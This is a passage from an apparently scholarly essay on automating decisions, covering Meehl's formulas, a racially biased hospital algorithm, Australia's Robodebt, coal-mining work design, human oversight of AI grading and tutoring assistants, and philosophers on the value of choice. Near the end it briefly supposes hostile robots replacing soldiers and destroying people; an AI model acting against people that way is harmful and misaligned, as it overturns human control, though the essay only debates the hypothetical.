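Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to formulas. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will expect him to stay at home, whereas the table does not account for the injury.

Meehl accepted that people can notice such things, but he replied that we can track their accuracy. If a clinician says a case is different, we should look up how often she has been right when she said so before.

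It is harder to pass this test than it sounds. Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no forecasts, is right 80 per cent of the time, and errs at the same cost in both directions. Whenever an expert reverses it, she is right only if it was wrong. She therefore improves on it only if she can pick out cases in which it is wrong more than half the time, although it is wrong in just a fifth of cases overall. A broken leg easily qualifies, but a hunch about an applicant's manner may not. (How people actually do when they can override an algorithm is a separate body of evidence.)

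Experts also tend to remember the formula's silliest errors. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Michigan dropped a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious mistakes, though he knew of no clinician shown to do better.

Recht makes a deeper complaint, that Meehl set up a "rigged game". Put everyone with the same recorded data into one group, and let *q* be the share of them to whom the event happens. A forecaster who has only those data must give them all the same probability, *p*. Score each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The group's average score, where lower is better, is

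*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. So the best forecast is the group's own rate, and the obvious source for it is past records. Recht argues that once everyone agrees to use the same data and to score by averages, statistical methods do best almost by definition. An expert can beat a well-made formula only if she has a fact that isn't in the formula or knows that the old rate no longer holds.

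He adds that a person cares more about what happens to her than about the average, which is true but does not show that she would do better with an expert. Dawes points out that making an exception for one person can harm another. A committee that admits a student with a low score because of some special talent turns away a student with a higher score, whose talents it may never have looked into. Dawes's reply is strong where places are limited, but weaker for parole, where releasing one prisoner need not keep another inside.

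### The wrong target

A formula can also accurately predict the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

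But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The software predicted cost well for both groups, so it underestimated Black patients' needs. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients. Choosing equally sick patients regardless of race would have raised the Black share of those put forward automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

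Applying the software consistently does not remove this bias, and a check on how well it predicted cost would have found nothing wrong. Doctors had some say in who joined the programme, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that they corrected only a small part of the bias. Rather than give the choice back to doctors, the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost, and the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score fell by 84 per cent. This result favours formulas, but outside researchers with separate records of health and cost were needed to discover the problem.

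### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes human checks from a rule that was already wrong. Centrelink, the benefits agency, calculated many payments from a person's fortnightly earnings, while the tax office held figures for the whole year. For a long time, officers had compared the two and investigated mismatches, for instance by asking an employer for pay records, before claiming that somebody owed money.

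From 2015 the government changed the procedure so that Centrelink wrote to people about the mismatch and left them to explain it, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not answer or could not find the evidence, Centrelink spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and charged them for the difference. By 2016 an online system was doing most of this without an officer looking at the case.

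A simplified example shows the fault in averaging income over a year. Suppose a student earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. For the other 13 she has no income and properly receives a benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 200 in a fortnight. Her average income over the year is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, which would have cut her benefit to 200. Averaging therefore produces an overpayment of 400 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or 5,200 dollars in all, even though she owes nothing.

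Averaging is correct for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings are not steady. It was also unlawful as proof of a debt, because the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income. Government lawyers had raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against averaged debts in several cases. The government did not appeal, but it kept using averages, and few people learnt of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. By then it had wrongly claimed at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people.

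The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after Centrelink pursued them for debts. The Commission treated the removal of people from the process as a major cause of the harm. It recommended that governments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to have them reviewed, and let independent experts examine the underlying rules.

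Defenders of formulas can fairly say that Robodebt was not the kind of rule Meehl had in mind. Recht distinguishes *mechanical* rules, which are any fixed procedures, from *actuarial* ones, which are based on how often something happened in the past. Robodebt was only mechanical, and nobody had shown that averaging gave the right answer. The government could easily have checked by running the averages on the many mismatches that officers had already investigated by hand and comparing the debts.

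Putting an officer back would not have been enough either, because in the scheme's first year staff still handled cases and applied averages as instructed. The useful check had been an officer who found out what the person had earned.

### What the argument needs

Before people can automate a decision, they need a measurable goal, and they often have to argue about what it should be. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker and opponents feared worse injuries. Both sides were arguing over particular bullets. Two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate each one on those criteria. Giving equal weight to stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, they found a bullet that did better than the standard one on all three, and the city adopted it. A formula can settle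 this kind of question once people have agreed on the criteria. Meehl left open-ended questions, which have no short list of possible answers, to clinicians.

Whoever runs the rule must also find out when it was wrong. A waiter who expects a table to tip badly may serve it carelessly, receive a small tip and feel that he judged well. Similarly, a bank doesn't see whether the applicants its model refuses would have repaid, but it can learn some of this by lending to a small random share of them and recording who repays.

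Conditions also have to stay roughly the same. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because populations change, while medical risk scores can go unchanged for decades after they stop working well. The range of usable data, however, keeps growing. Meehl needed someone to turn a patient's story into numbers, but language models can now read the notes.

Finally, the test has to use cases that played no part in building the rule. In the Illinois grades study, a formula fitted to students' results correlated with those results at 0.69, but at only 0.57 when the researchers applied the same weights to other students. Equal weights had given a correlation of 0.60. The people the rule would replace should be tested on the same cases, since a rule that makes many errors may still do better than they do. Because conditions change, someone also has to repeat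 the test after the rule has taken over, and by then there may be no officers still making the decision to compare the rule with.

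## The case for keeping people at the centre of the system

Meehl and his successors compared a person with a formula on one judgement at a time. Researchers in the *sociotechnical* tradition instead studied how well people and machines do a whole job together, starting in British coal mines after the Second World War. Trist reports in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that output there had not kept pace with mechanisation and that miners were missing a fifth of their shifts.

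### What the machinery did to the miners

In 1951, Eric Trist of the Tavistock Institute in London and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*. Before mechanisation, miners usually worked a short stretch of coal in small groups, often a pair with a helper. They cut the coal, loaded it and propped up the roof themselves, and if the roof was bad they could slow down without disrupting anyone else's work. Trist and Bamforth called this "responsible autonomy".

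With mechanical cutters and conveyors, managers opened a single face up to 200 yards long, the *longwall*, and spread about forty men over three shifts. One shift cut the coal, a second moved the conveyor and extended the tunnels, and a third shovelled the coal out. Each man did one of seven jobs. If the cutters did theirs badly, the shovellers found out hours later, after the cutters had gone home. Supervisors now had to coordinate work that a pair of miners had previously coordinated by talking. Trist and Bamforth reported that miners blamed the other shifts, looked out for themselves, missed work more often and came to treat low output as normal.

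When Bamforth went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire, he found miners in a new seam who used more machinery than the old pairs had and still worked in groups that swapped jobs and largely managed themselves. Trist concluded that managers elsewhere had mistaken one way of organising the work for the only way the technology allowed.

In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 14 groups each earned money for their own task. On the "composite" face, one team shared its pay equally, rotated between jobs and shifts as it chose, and went straight on to whatever task came next.

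| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the team | 38 | 41 |
| Working time spent outside the main tasks | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts missed | 20% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Tons of coal per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The last row is the fairest comparison of output because it adjusts for the composite face's thicker coal and better haulage. Much of the difference came from work that one group made for another. On the conventional face, the fillers left an average of 11 per cent of the coal behind, and management paid the next shift to clear it. Nobody had much reason to object, since everyone got paid for the extra work.

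Trist and colleagues compared only one face of each kind, and they claim to have established only the direction of the effect. Pay also differed between the two faces, and men who share a bonus have a reason to help each other whether or not they run their own shifts. A further comparison looked at two composite teams that worked side by side under the same pay agreement. One moved its men freely between jobs, while men in the other mostly kept to one job and one place. The team that rotated got out 2 to 3 per cent more of the available coal. When the work became heavier, single days off doubled in the team that did not rotate and hardly changed in the team that did. With pay held constant, rotation seems to have raised output a little and reduced strain rather more.

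Managers were slow to copy the miners. AMED's *Sustainability of organisational change* quotes Trist's recollection that the Divisional Board feared the change in power that self-governing groups would bring. Firms in Scandinavia, Western Europe and the United States tried sociotechnical designs in the 1960s and 1970s. In *The story of socio-technical design*, Mumford (2006) links the movement's decline over the next two decades to a harsher economy, in which firms cut costs and adopted lean production. In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, Allsop and Wray found that groups in the British pits kept their autonomy as pay and technology changed, but lost it when managers imposed full automation and surveillance of how the men worked.

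### Leaving the method to the worker

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, turned this experience into nine rules for designers in *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* (1976). The best known, *minimum critical specification*, is that designers should specify what is essential about the work and nothing more. Mumford traces the idea to Herbst, who held that managers should tell workers what to do and let them work out how. The composite team, for example, decided who did which job on which shift, while supervisors kept their legal duties to test for gas and enforce the rules on roof supports.

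The principle would let a bank limit the total risk a branch takes on, but it would count against software that makes a loan officer open documents in a set order. Another of Cherns's rules is that information should go first to the people who need it to act, so an officer would learn promptly which of her loans had failed. Meehl wanted someone to keep this kind of record, and Cherns would give it to the officer whose judgement it measures.

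The principle's weakness is that it provides no way to decide what is essential. Few people would have considered the shape of a drug's container essential before hospital staff injected vincristine into the wrong part of the body. A designer who expects people to make many mistakes will consider many things essential.

Mike Cooley, a design engineer and trade unionist at Lucas Aerospace, extended the argument from the organisation of work to its tools. The title of his book *Architect or Bee?* (1980) comes from Karl Marx, who wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he pictures the building before he makes it. Cooley feared that computer-aided design and computer-controlled machine tools would leave a few people to plan the work while everyone else carried out instructions. He also thought that craftsmen know a good deal about their materials that they can't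 put into words, and that this knowledge would be lost if engineers programmed only what somebody could state.

Cooley wanted machines that need the worker's skill to run. One example was the *telechiric* device, which copies the movements of a skilled person's hands at a distance, much like the undersea arms that Sheridan and Verplank studied. It would let a miner judge the rock himself from somewhere safe. A fully automatic mining machine would keep him just as safe, so Cooley's preference has to rest either on the miner's judgement being better than the machine's or on the value of the craft to the miner.

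### Computers that extend a person's reach

Some computer scientists had also wanted machines that worked with people instead of replacing them, although their focus was mental rather than manual work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that he had tracked his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent hours putting other researchers' data into comparable form, then needed only seconds to see the answer. He wanted computers to do this preparation while people set the goals, framed the questions and judged the results.

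Licklider, like Whitehead, wanted to save thought for the places that need it. Douglas Engelbart went further in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as one system, and proposed to improve them together. His opening example is an architect who changes a building's design on a screen and explores the consequences of each change. *Augmentation* now usually means that a person and a machine together do better than the person alone.

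Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He conceded that machines might eventually do most of the thinking by themselves, and said this might take 10 years or 500. His argument supports keeping people at the centre only while they contribute something, which is less than Cooley wanted.

In 1997, Shneiderman and Maes debated whether software should act without waiting for an instruction. Shneiderman defended *direct manipulation*, in which a person acts on things she can see and watches the result change, for instance by moving a slider to narrow a list of houses for sale. Maes argued, as *Automation* summarises her case, that an agent can do things such a tool can't, such as keep watch while its user is busy and carry what it has learnt about her from one program to the next. Shneiderman also objected to designs that present software as a person, because they confuse human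 responsibilities with those of machines.

Their views were closer by the end, since both wanted people to be able to manipulate the agents directly. A mail-sorting agent built that way might display its rules, let the user change one, and show her which messages would move before moving them.

### High automation with high control

Shneiderman's 2020 paper, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, generalises this compromise by putting automation and human control on separate axes. A bicycle has little automation and gives its rider a lot of control, while an airbag is highly automated and gives the driver almost none. Shneiderman places the digital camera high on both axes.

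The camera bears him out. How bright a photograph looks depends on the size of the lens opening and on how long the shutter stays open. Photographers describe the opening by a number, *N*, and a larger *N* means a smaller hole. If the shutter stays open for *t* seconds, then for a given scene and sensor setting the camera has to keep

*N*² / *t*

constant. Suppose *N* = 8 and *t* = 1/125 gives a good exposure, so the constant is 64 × 125 = 8,000. A photographer who wants a blurred background turns a dial to *N* = 4. The camera then sets the time to 1/500 of a second, because 16 × 500 is also 8,000. She has decided how the picture should look, and the camera has done the arithmetic.

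Automatic exposure is sometimes wrong. Light meters are typically set for scenes of average brightness, so a snowfield comes out grey. The photographer sees the grey snow on the screen, turns another dial to double the exposure and takes the picture again. She keeps control despite the automation because she can see the result at once and a mistake does almost no harm. It also helps that the picture is for her and choosing the look is easy to separate from working out the exposure time.

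An airbag is different because it has to inflate within about a twentieth of a second, and people take around a fifth of a second to react to even a simple signal. An airbag that waited for the driver to approve or veto it would be useless. Shneiderman's placement of the airbag shows that he accepts this. High automation and high control can go together, but only where a person has time to exercise control and some part of the task left to control.

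Drivers neither set an airbag's crash threshold nor study its failures, but Shneiderman could reply that people still control airbags because engineers and investigators do these things. A bank could likewise say its lending is under human control because managers can adjust the model, even though loan officers can't change a result and applicants can't question one. We need to know whose control Shneiderman's control axis measures before we place a design on it.

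### Four arguments that need different evidence

People who want to keep workers or users at the centre often give several reasons at once. Different evidence counts against each reason, so it helps to consider them separately.

One argument for keeping people at the centre is that they can deal with events the designers did not foresee. Fred Emery, a researcher at the Tavistock Institute, recommended "redundancy of functions", meaning that each member of a team can do more jobs than an ordinary day requires. The team can then rearrange itself when something goes wrong. This argument is about performance, so it holds only while people handle surprises better than machines do. It also depends on people staying in practice, and Bainbridge argued that automation tends to take that practice away.

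The claim that skilled work is better work concerns the worker's life. *The State of Human-Centredness in AI and automation* (2021), a practitioner's blog post, quotes Nehemiah Jordan, who worked on an American air defence system and wrote about it in the 1960s. Jordan held that a satisfying job must use skill, have meaning and carry real responsibility. A machine's greater accuracy does not refute this. But a loan applicant gains nothing from her officer's satisfaction unless it makes him better at his work, and she can reasonably refuse to accept a worse decision for its sake. The early sociotechnical researchers could largely avoid this conflict, because in their best-known case the better jobs also produced more coal.

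Control over work is also a form of power. Allsop and Wray's account suggests that the miners' freedom depended partly on managers being unable to see what they did. Measuring efficiency can't settle how much of that freedom they ought to have had. The composite team's members won control over how they worked but gave up many chances to bargain. On the conventional face, 14 groups could each press for a better price, and supervisors had to haggle over a list of 170 items, while the composite team's agreement had seven. Workers can also use power against the people they serve, as when a loan officer with wide discretion favours his friends.

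In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that a worker replaced by a machine loses her bargaining power because her employer no longer needs her. If the machine instead extends what she can do, she is still needed and can claim a share of the gain. He adds that building machines to imitate people limits how much there is to share. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated all the work of the time, Greeks would have had plenty of pots and tunics, but none of the things nobody yet knew how to make. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, businesses and governments all favour replacement too much, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

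It is hard to tell from a tool alone whether it extends people or replaces them. A spreadsheet extends the accountant who uses it, but if it lets her do the work of five, it also replaces four of her colleagues unless clients want five times as much accounting. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents as their firm introduced software that suggested replies. The software increased the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 14 per cent on average, and by 34 per cent for the least experienced and least skilled. This is encouraging for people who start at the bottom, but higher output may not raise their pay, and the firm may later need fewer agents. Replacement can also spread gains widely if competition turns the savings into lower prices.

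### Whether the system needs people at all

In *Are Humans Still Necessary?* (2023), Peter Hancock challenges his own field, ergonomics, for assuming that people belong in the systems it studies. People have already moved from working the controls to supervising them, and he expects them to lose that role next, then maintenance and perhaps design. He points to mines without miners and dairy farms without farmers. Firms rebuild workplaces to suit machines, and in time people may not be able to work in them. Those who pay for work care about its cost, not who does it. Hancock does not welcome any of this. He expects serious social disorder, notes that nobody voted for these changes, and more or less admits that he is writing a polemic.

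Jordan encountered the same reasoning sixty years earlier. In a 1954 paper on the design of control systems, Birmingham and Taylor wrote that, mathematically speaking, man "is best when doing least". Jordan observed that the least a person can do is nothing, which implies that designers should remove him altogether. He thought this conclusion ridiculous, and took it as a reason to stop asking whether people or machines are better at a task and to design tasks that they do together. Hancock can accept the deduction but deny that it is ridiculous, since some mines now run without human operators.

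Shneiderman replies by listing what human experts still offer, including judgement, social skill, the ability to reflect on their own performance and, last, the acceptance of moral and legal responsibility for what they do. Hancock regards such lists, from Fitts's onwards, as wishful, and machines may well acquire most of these skills. But a machine doesn't become able to accept responsibility by performing better. A manager can accept it without anyone sitting at the controls, however, so Shneiderman's reply is a stronger argument for keeping people in the organisation than for having them operate the system.

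If Hancock is right about the future, the argument that people handle surprises better will fail in one industry after another. The other arguments do not depend on people outperforming machines. Hancock's point about cost predicts only what firms will do, and anyone worried about power or how gains are shared would see it as a reason to act sooner.

### Supervising a machine as a job

Where people stay in the system, their job is increasingly to check what a machine has done. Two recent studies examined this work using a model from organisational psychology, in which a good job is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

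In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experienced graders to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's, but later agreed that this could not work. Some felt useless, bored or tired. One participant looked for students whom the system might fail by mistake, and enjoyed the task more than the others did. The graders then designed their own screens in four groups. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. That group and one other left out any button for approving single answers, so that users would not feel they had to mark everything again.

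That was a short exercise in a role new to the graders. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. 159 students talked to an AI learning assistant, and each tutor read logs of past conversations and commented on at least five a week. The tutors had plenty of freedom and could manage the workload. But they found the work repetitive, missed the contact with students they valued in tutoring, and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One said the job was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons".

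After two months the researchers added several features, including a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing them with other tutors. They also changed the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' comments. Tutors liked the filter and the sharing but still doubted that their comments mattered. They had reason to, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first, so the assistant changed only once. Some of the frustration therefore came from how this course used the tutors' work, and tutors might have been happier in a course that acted on their comments every week.

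The tutors had much of the miners' freedom but did not see a whole job through. The composite team had to deal with any coal it left behind, whereas a tutor who flagged a poor explanation seldom learnt whether the next student got a better one. Nobody had applied the other half of Cherns's principle either, which was to specify the essentials, in this case how the assistant ought to behave. The tutors gave contradictory comments, noticed this and asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can supply one, and that somebody, such as the teaching team, has to decide what the assistant should do and take responsibility for it.

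## The case that choosing has a value of its own

Several philosophers think a person would lose something by leaving a choice to a machine, even if the machine chose better than she would, cost less and never broke down.

John Stuart Mill made the classic case in *On Liberty* (1859), though he was arguing against custom and mentions machines only in passing. He gives three reasons why a person shouldn't simply do what others do. Their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. Even if they interpreted it correctly, their way of living may not suit someone else. And a person who follows a custom merely because it is the custom, even a good one that suits them, gets no practice in working out what is best or in wanting it.

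Mill's first two reasons need not apply to software that recommends a career or a diet, because it can draw on more people's experience than any village had and fit its advice to the individual. His point about practice still applies however good the advice becomes. He writes that mental and moral powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used".

Whitehead compared thought to cavalry charges and wanted to save it for decisive moments. Mill thought that making choices also keeps people's judgement strong. The two views are fairly easy to reconcile, because someone who stops doing arithmetic in her head probably loses little judgement, while someone who stops weighing up which job to take may lose a good deal. How much people actually lose is an empirical question, and Mill offers no evidence on it.

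Mill has a further argument that doesn't depend on practice. A man might stay on a good path without ever using his judgement, and Mill asks what would then be "his comparative worth as a human being". He imagines "automatons in human form" that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers. He says it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the men and women of his own day for them, although he thinks those men and women are poor specimens of what people could become.

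The passage is weaker evidence against automation than it first appears, because Mill imagines replacing the people themselves with machines. A society that automates its harvest still has its people, and what they become depends on what they do instead. His list also mixes activities like growing corn, where the product is just as good whoever does the work, with activities like prayer, which is hardly prayer unless someone means it.

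In *Democracy in America* (1840), Tocqueville described a mild, protective government that would spare citizens "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". He thought having to obey in small daily matters would wear people down more than having to obey occasionally in great ones, and eventually leave them unable to choose their rulers well.

### Reasons to want a choice

Mill doesn't say which choices matter most. In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon helps answer that question by asking why people want an outcome to depend on their own response. He describes three kinds of value that having a choice can have, but doesn't claim they are the only ones.

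The most obvious value of choosing is *instrumental*. A diner wants to order from the menu himself because he is then likely to get what he likes. This depends on how much he knows about the food, whether he is sober, and whether anyone else could choose better. In an unfamiliar restaurant, he may eat better if his friends order for him.

Choosing has *demonstrative* value when the result shows something about the chooser. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would pick something she liked better. The present means more if it reflects his feelings about her, his memory of what she enjoys and the time he was willing to spend.

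*Symbolic* value concerns a person's standing. If people normally make a decision for themselves unless they are incompetent, taking that decision away from someone marks them as incompetent. Scanlon might rather order a worse dinner himself than let someone else order and reveal to the whole table how little he knows about food.

Now suppose shopping software knows what his wife has bought and admired in the last ten years, and picks presents she likes more than the ones he chooses.

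| Kind of value | Why he might choose the present himself | What changes if the software chooses better |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | To get something she will like | This becomes a reason to use the software |
| Demonstrative | To show attention, memory and care | He loses most of it, since the present reflects stored records |
| Symbolic | Because adults choose presents for their own partners | He loses it if someone imposes the software on him, but perhaps not if he asks for it |

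Sunstein's rule for when to leave a choice alone, *C* + *S* > *D*, has no term for the last two rows. Let *V* be what choosing is worth to a person apart from the result. She then does better to leave the choice alone when

*C* + *S* > *D* + *V*.

If the husband's search takes time worth 40 to him, his mistakes lose him 30 on average and the software's lose him 10, he should delegate unless *V* is more than 60. But on Scanlon's account *V* depends partly on that time, because the husband's willingness to spend it is part of what the present shows. A service that cut the search to a minute would save him nearly all of the time and might destroy much of *V*. Pension plans don't raise this problem, because few people want their choice of fund to express devotion.

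The value of making a choice oneself can also be negative. If a friend and a stranger apply for the same job, Scanlon might want someone else to decide, so that nobody takes the result as a sign of how he weighs merit against loyalty.

### When having the choice is the problem

In *Is more choice better than less?*, first published in 1982, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues that more choice can leave a person worse off. The usual objection is that anyone who doesn't want an extra option can ignore it. Dworkin replies that an option can change somebody's situation even if she never takes it.

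Teaching notes from Pomona College discuss his example of prenatal testing. Once doctors could detect conditions such as Down's syndrome before birth, and the law allowed abortion, having a child with such a condition became more of a choice. People who would once have offered the parents only sympathy may now expect them to justify themselves. Even parents who refuse the test have to justify that decision.

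Other people's options matter too. The political philosopher John Rawls thought that people designing a just society would want the widest liberty because nobody has to use it. *Dworkin on choice* (Green, 2012) describes Dworkin's reply that everyone else gets the same liberty. A woman who would never pollute a river may still object to a liberty that lets her neighbours do so.

The anniversary present shows how an option can do harm just by being available. If custom required every husband to bring roses, his wife would learn nothing about him from the roses. Once he can pick from a million things, roses may look like laziness, and ignoring the other things doesn't help, since his wife knows he could have bought them. If software can choose presents, he also has to answer for whether he used it.

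Dworkin sees intrinsic value in being recognised as someone capable of choosing, so he does not conclude that choice is only a means to other things. The value he describes is close to Scanlon's symbolic value. *The concise argument*, a medical ethics editorial, reports that Tom Walker makes a similar case about healthcare. A patient may have no opinion about which of two similar antibiotics to take but still mind if her doctor assumes she is incapable of forming one.

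Philosophers still disagree about whether extra options are worth having. *Do we have too much choice* rejects the view, which it attributes to Dworkin among others, that more choice stops mattering above roughly the level that well-off people in rich countries enjoy. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, derives a paradox from five conditions that he thinks should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. These disputes are mostly about how many options a person has, whereas automation more often changes who chooses among the same options.

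Scanlon's account also gives a test for laws that remove a choice for people's own good. Such a law seems justified when people who choose badly risk a very serious loss, when the circumstances make them likely to choose badly, when the choice expresses little about them, and when nearly everyone is prone to the mistake, so the law is not an insult to any particular group. Scanlon thinks that making drivers wear seat belts takes almost nothing of value from them, though he knows that some people resent even a reminder buzzer. A rule that made software choose everyone's presents would fail the test, because a bad present does little harm and choosing one expresses a great deal about the giver.

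### Danaher on moral agency

Scanlon and Dworkin consider one choice at a time. Danaher (2017), in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, asks what would happen if machines took over most of them. He distinguishes a *moral agent*, who acts and can answer for what she does, from a *moral patient*, to whom others can do good or harm. A healthy adult is both, and a baby is only a patient. His argument runs as follows:

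1. Anything that suppresses people's moral agency threatens some of the values on which their civilisation rests.
2. There is good reason to think that present and future trends in robotics and AI will suppress it.
3. So there is good reason to think that these trends threaten those values.

Danaher supports the first premise in three ways. An ethical tradition dating back to ancient Greece holds that living well means developing traits such as courage and honesty. Liberal states leave citizens alone on the assumption that they can direct their own lives. And much moral progress has come from recognising the agency of people who had been denied it, notably slaves and women.

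The historical point is the least convincing. Slaves suffered because other people refused to let them act, but nobody is stopping a woman who lets software plan her week from planning it herself. The point about liberal states also has a gap. Danaher accepts that machines can't take away people's status as moral agents, and a state's duty to leave people alone may depend on that status rather than on how often they use it.

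To support the second premise, he starts from four capacities that make agency possible: sensing, processing information, acting on it and learning. An ordinary car extends its driver's agency because it takes her further than she could walk, while she still watches the road and decides where to go. A fully self-driving car takes over the whole activity, including its moral part, such as looking out for cyclists.

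Danaher doesn't think this would matter much by itself. Someone who no longer drives can put her effort into something else, and he accepts that losing agency in one part of life could increase it overall, which is close to what Whitehead hoped. So the second premise holds only if machines also take over the other areas of life where people might use their agency. Danaher thinks three trends could together have that effect.

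Machines may replace most workers, who would lose a place where they provide for others and develop virtues. A basic income would pay their bills, but they would be receiving support instead of earning it. They might turn to public life, but he expects algorithms there to recommend decisions that officials cannot understand well enough to challenge. An official who refuses somebody welfare because a program predicts fraud is "little more than a 'rubber stamp'". Private life remains, but apps already suggest romantic partners and prompt people to exercise.

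Danaher treats agency as a power that people can use more or less, and compares it to a muscle that wastes without exercise. His argument depends on this, because if agency were a status that a being either has or lacks, as most philosophers believe, no machine could reduce it. Small children understand less than adults and can do less, so they are more like patients than agents. People also differ in how willing they are to use their agency. Danaher imagines a philosophy student who reads an argument for giving to charity, examines it, accepts it and reorganises her life around it. She uses her agency more fully than someone equally able who lets others look after him.

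The comparison with a muscle does not distinguish between a person who has stopped making decisions but still could and one who has lost the ability. Only the loss of ability would be hard to reverse, and Danaher offers no evidence that it happens.

Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, argues that Danaher makes two unstated assumptions. One is that the machines will be friendly or at least neutral. Robots that could replace every worker could also replace soldiers and police, and if they were hostile, people would either resist, which takes agency, or be destroyed. This objection does little to weaken Danaher's argument, since he can reply that he is only describing what happens if the machines don't turn hostile.

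Chan's other, stronger objection is that Danaher shows people will be tempted to let assistants run their private lives, but not that most will give in. Chan cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give people any experiences they wanted if they plugged in for life. Many readers say they would refuse, because they want to live their own lives and be a certain kind of person. They might also refuse to let an assistant make nearly all their decisions.

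Hardly anyone will face a single decision of that kind, though. An assistant might take over the shopping one year and the replies to friends the next, and each step could look sensible by itself. The pension studies partly support both sides, since many employees stayed with a default, yet most turned down the first automatic increase. Chan admits that people who mean to resist may still give in, but puts the burden on Danaher to show that most will.

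### A world with less evil

Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, finds Danaher's forecast plausible and asks whether the outcome would be so bad. She compares this question with the old theological problem of why a perfectly good and all-powerful God allows evil. One answer is that God could prevent human wrongdoing only by denying people free will, and that free will is worth the harm it brings.

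Automation might present people with a similar dilemma. If machines came to make far fewer wrong decisions than people, even if they still made some, humanity would have to choose between a world with less evil and one in which people go on acting as moral agents. Berber confines the dilemma to high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine or law, because the possible gain from automating other decisions is too small to set against the loss.

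She grants that the comparison is inexact. People who leave decisions to machines still have free will and could start making those decisions again, whereas people created without free will could not. But she thinks that never acting as moral agents again would have the same consequences as being unable to.

Berber considers three ways out. One is for people to accept the machines' decisions, as they already accept those of courts. A man whose neighbour has cheated him leaves the punishment to a judge, because people are poor judges of their own disputes, and most societies regard this arrangement as an achievement. Another is to give up such systems, as some writers propose for autonomous weapons and for models that nobody can interpret, although a ban might prevent useful inventions.

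The remaining option is to keep a human in the loop who receives reasons with each recommendation. Berber finds this the most attractive option in theory but sees practical obstacles. The most complex models may be unable to give adequate reasons, and a patient may not have time to wait for a doctor's check. A person may also be afraid to disagree with a system that makes fewer mistakes than she does. Berber suggests resolving the dilemma separately for each use, so that a society might give up some agency to save hundreds of lives but not to raise profits.

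Her dilemma treats humanity as a single party that bears the losses and receives the benefits, but in practice these often fall on different people. If a doctor insists on making her own diagnoses, she keeps her agency and her patients suffer from her mistakes. They could fairly object that her moral development is not their concern. She would also still be a moral agent if a machine made the diagnoses, since she would have to break bad news and help patients decide whether a treatment was worth its side effects.

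### Making wrongdoing impossible

A device can take away a moral choice without making a better one. A car with an alcohol lock tests the driver's breath and won't start if she has drunk too much. The law tells her not to drive drunk and threatens to punish her if she does, but the lock stops her whatever she thinks of the law.

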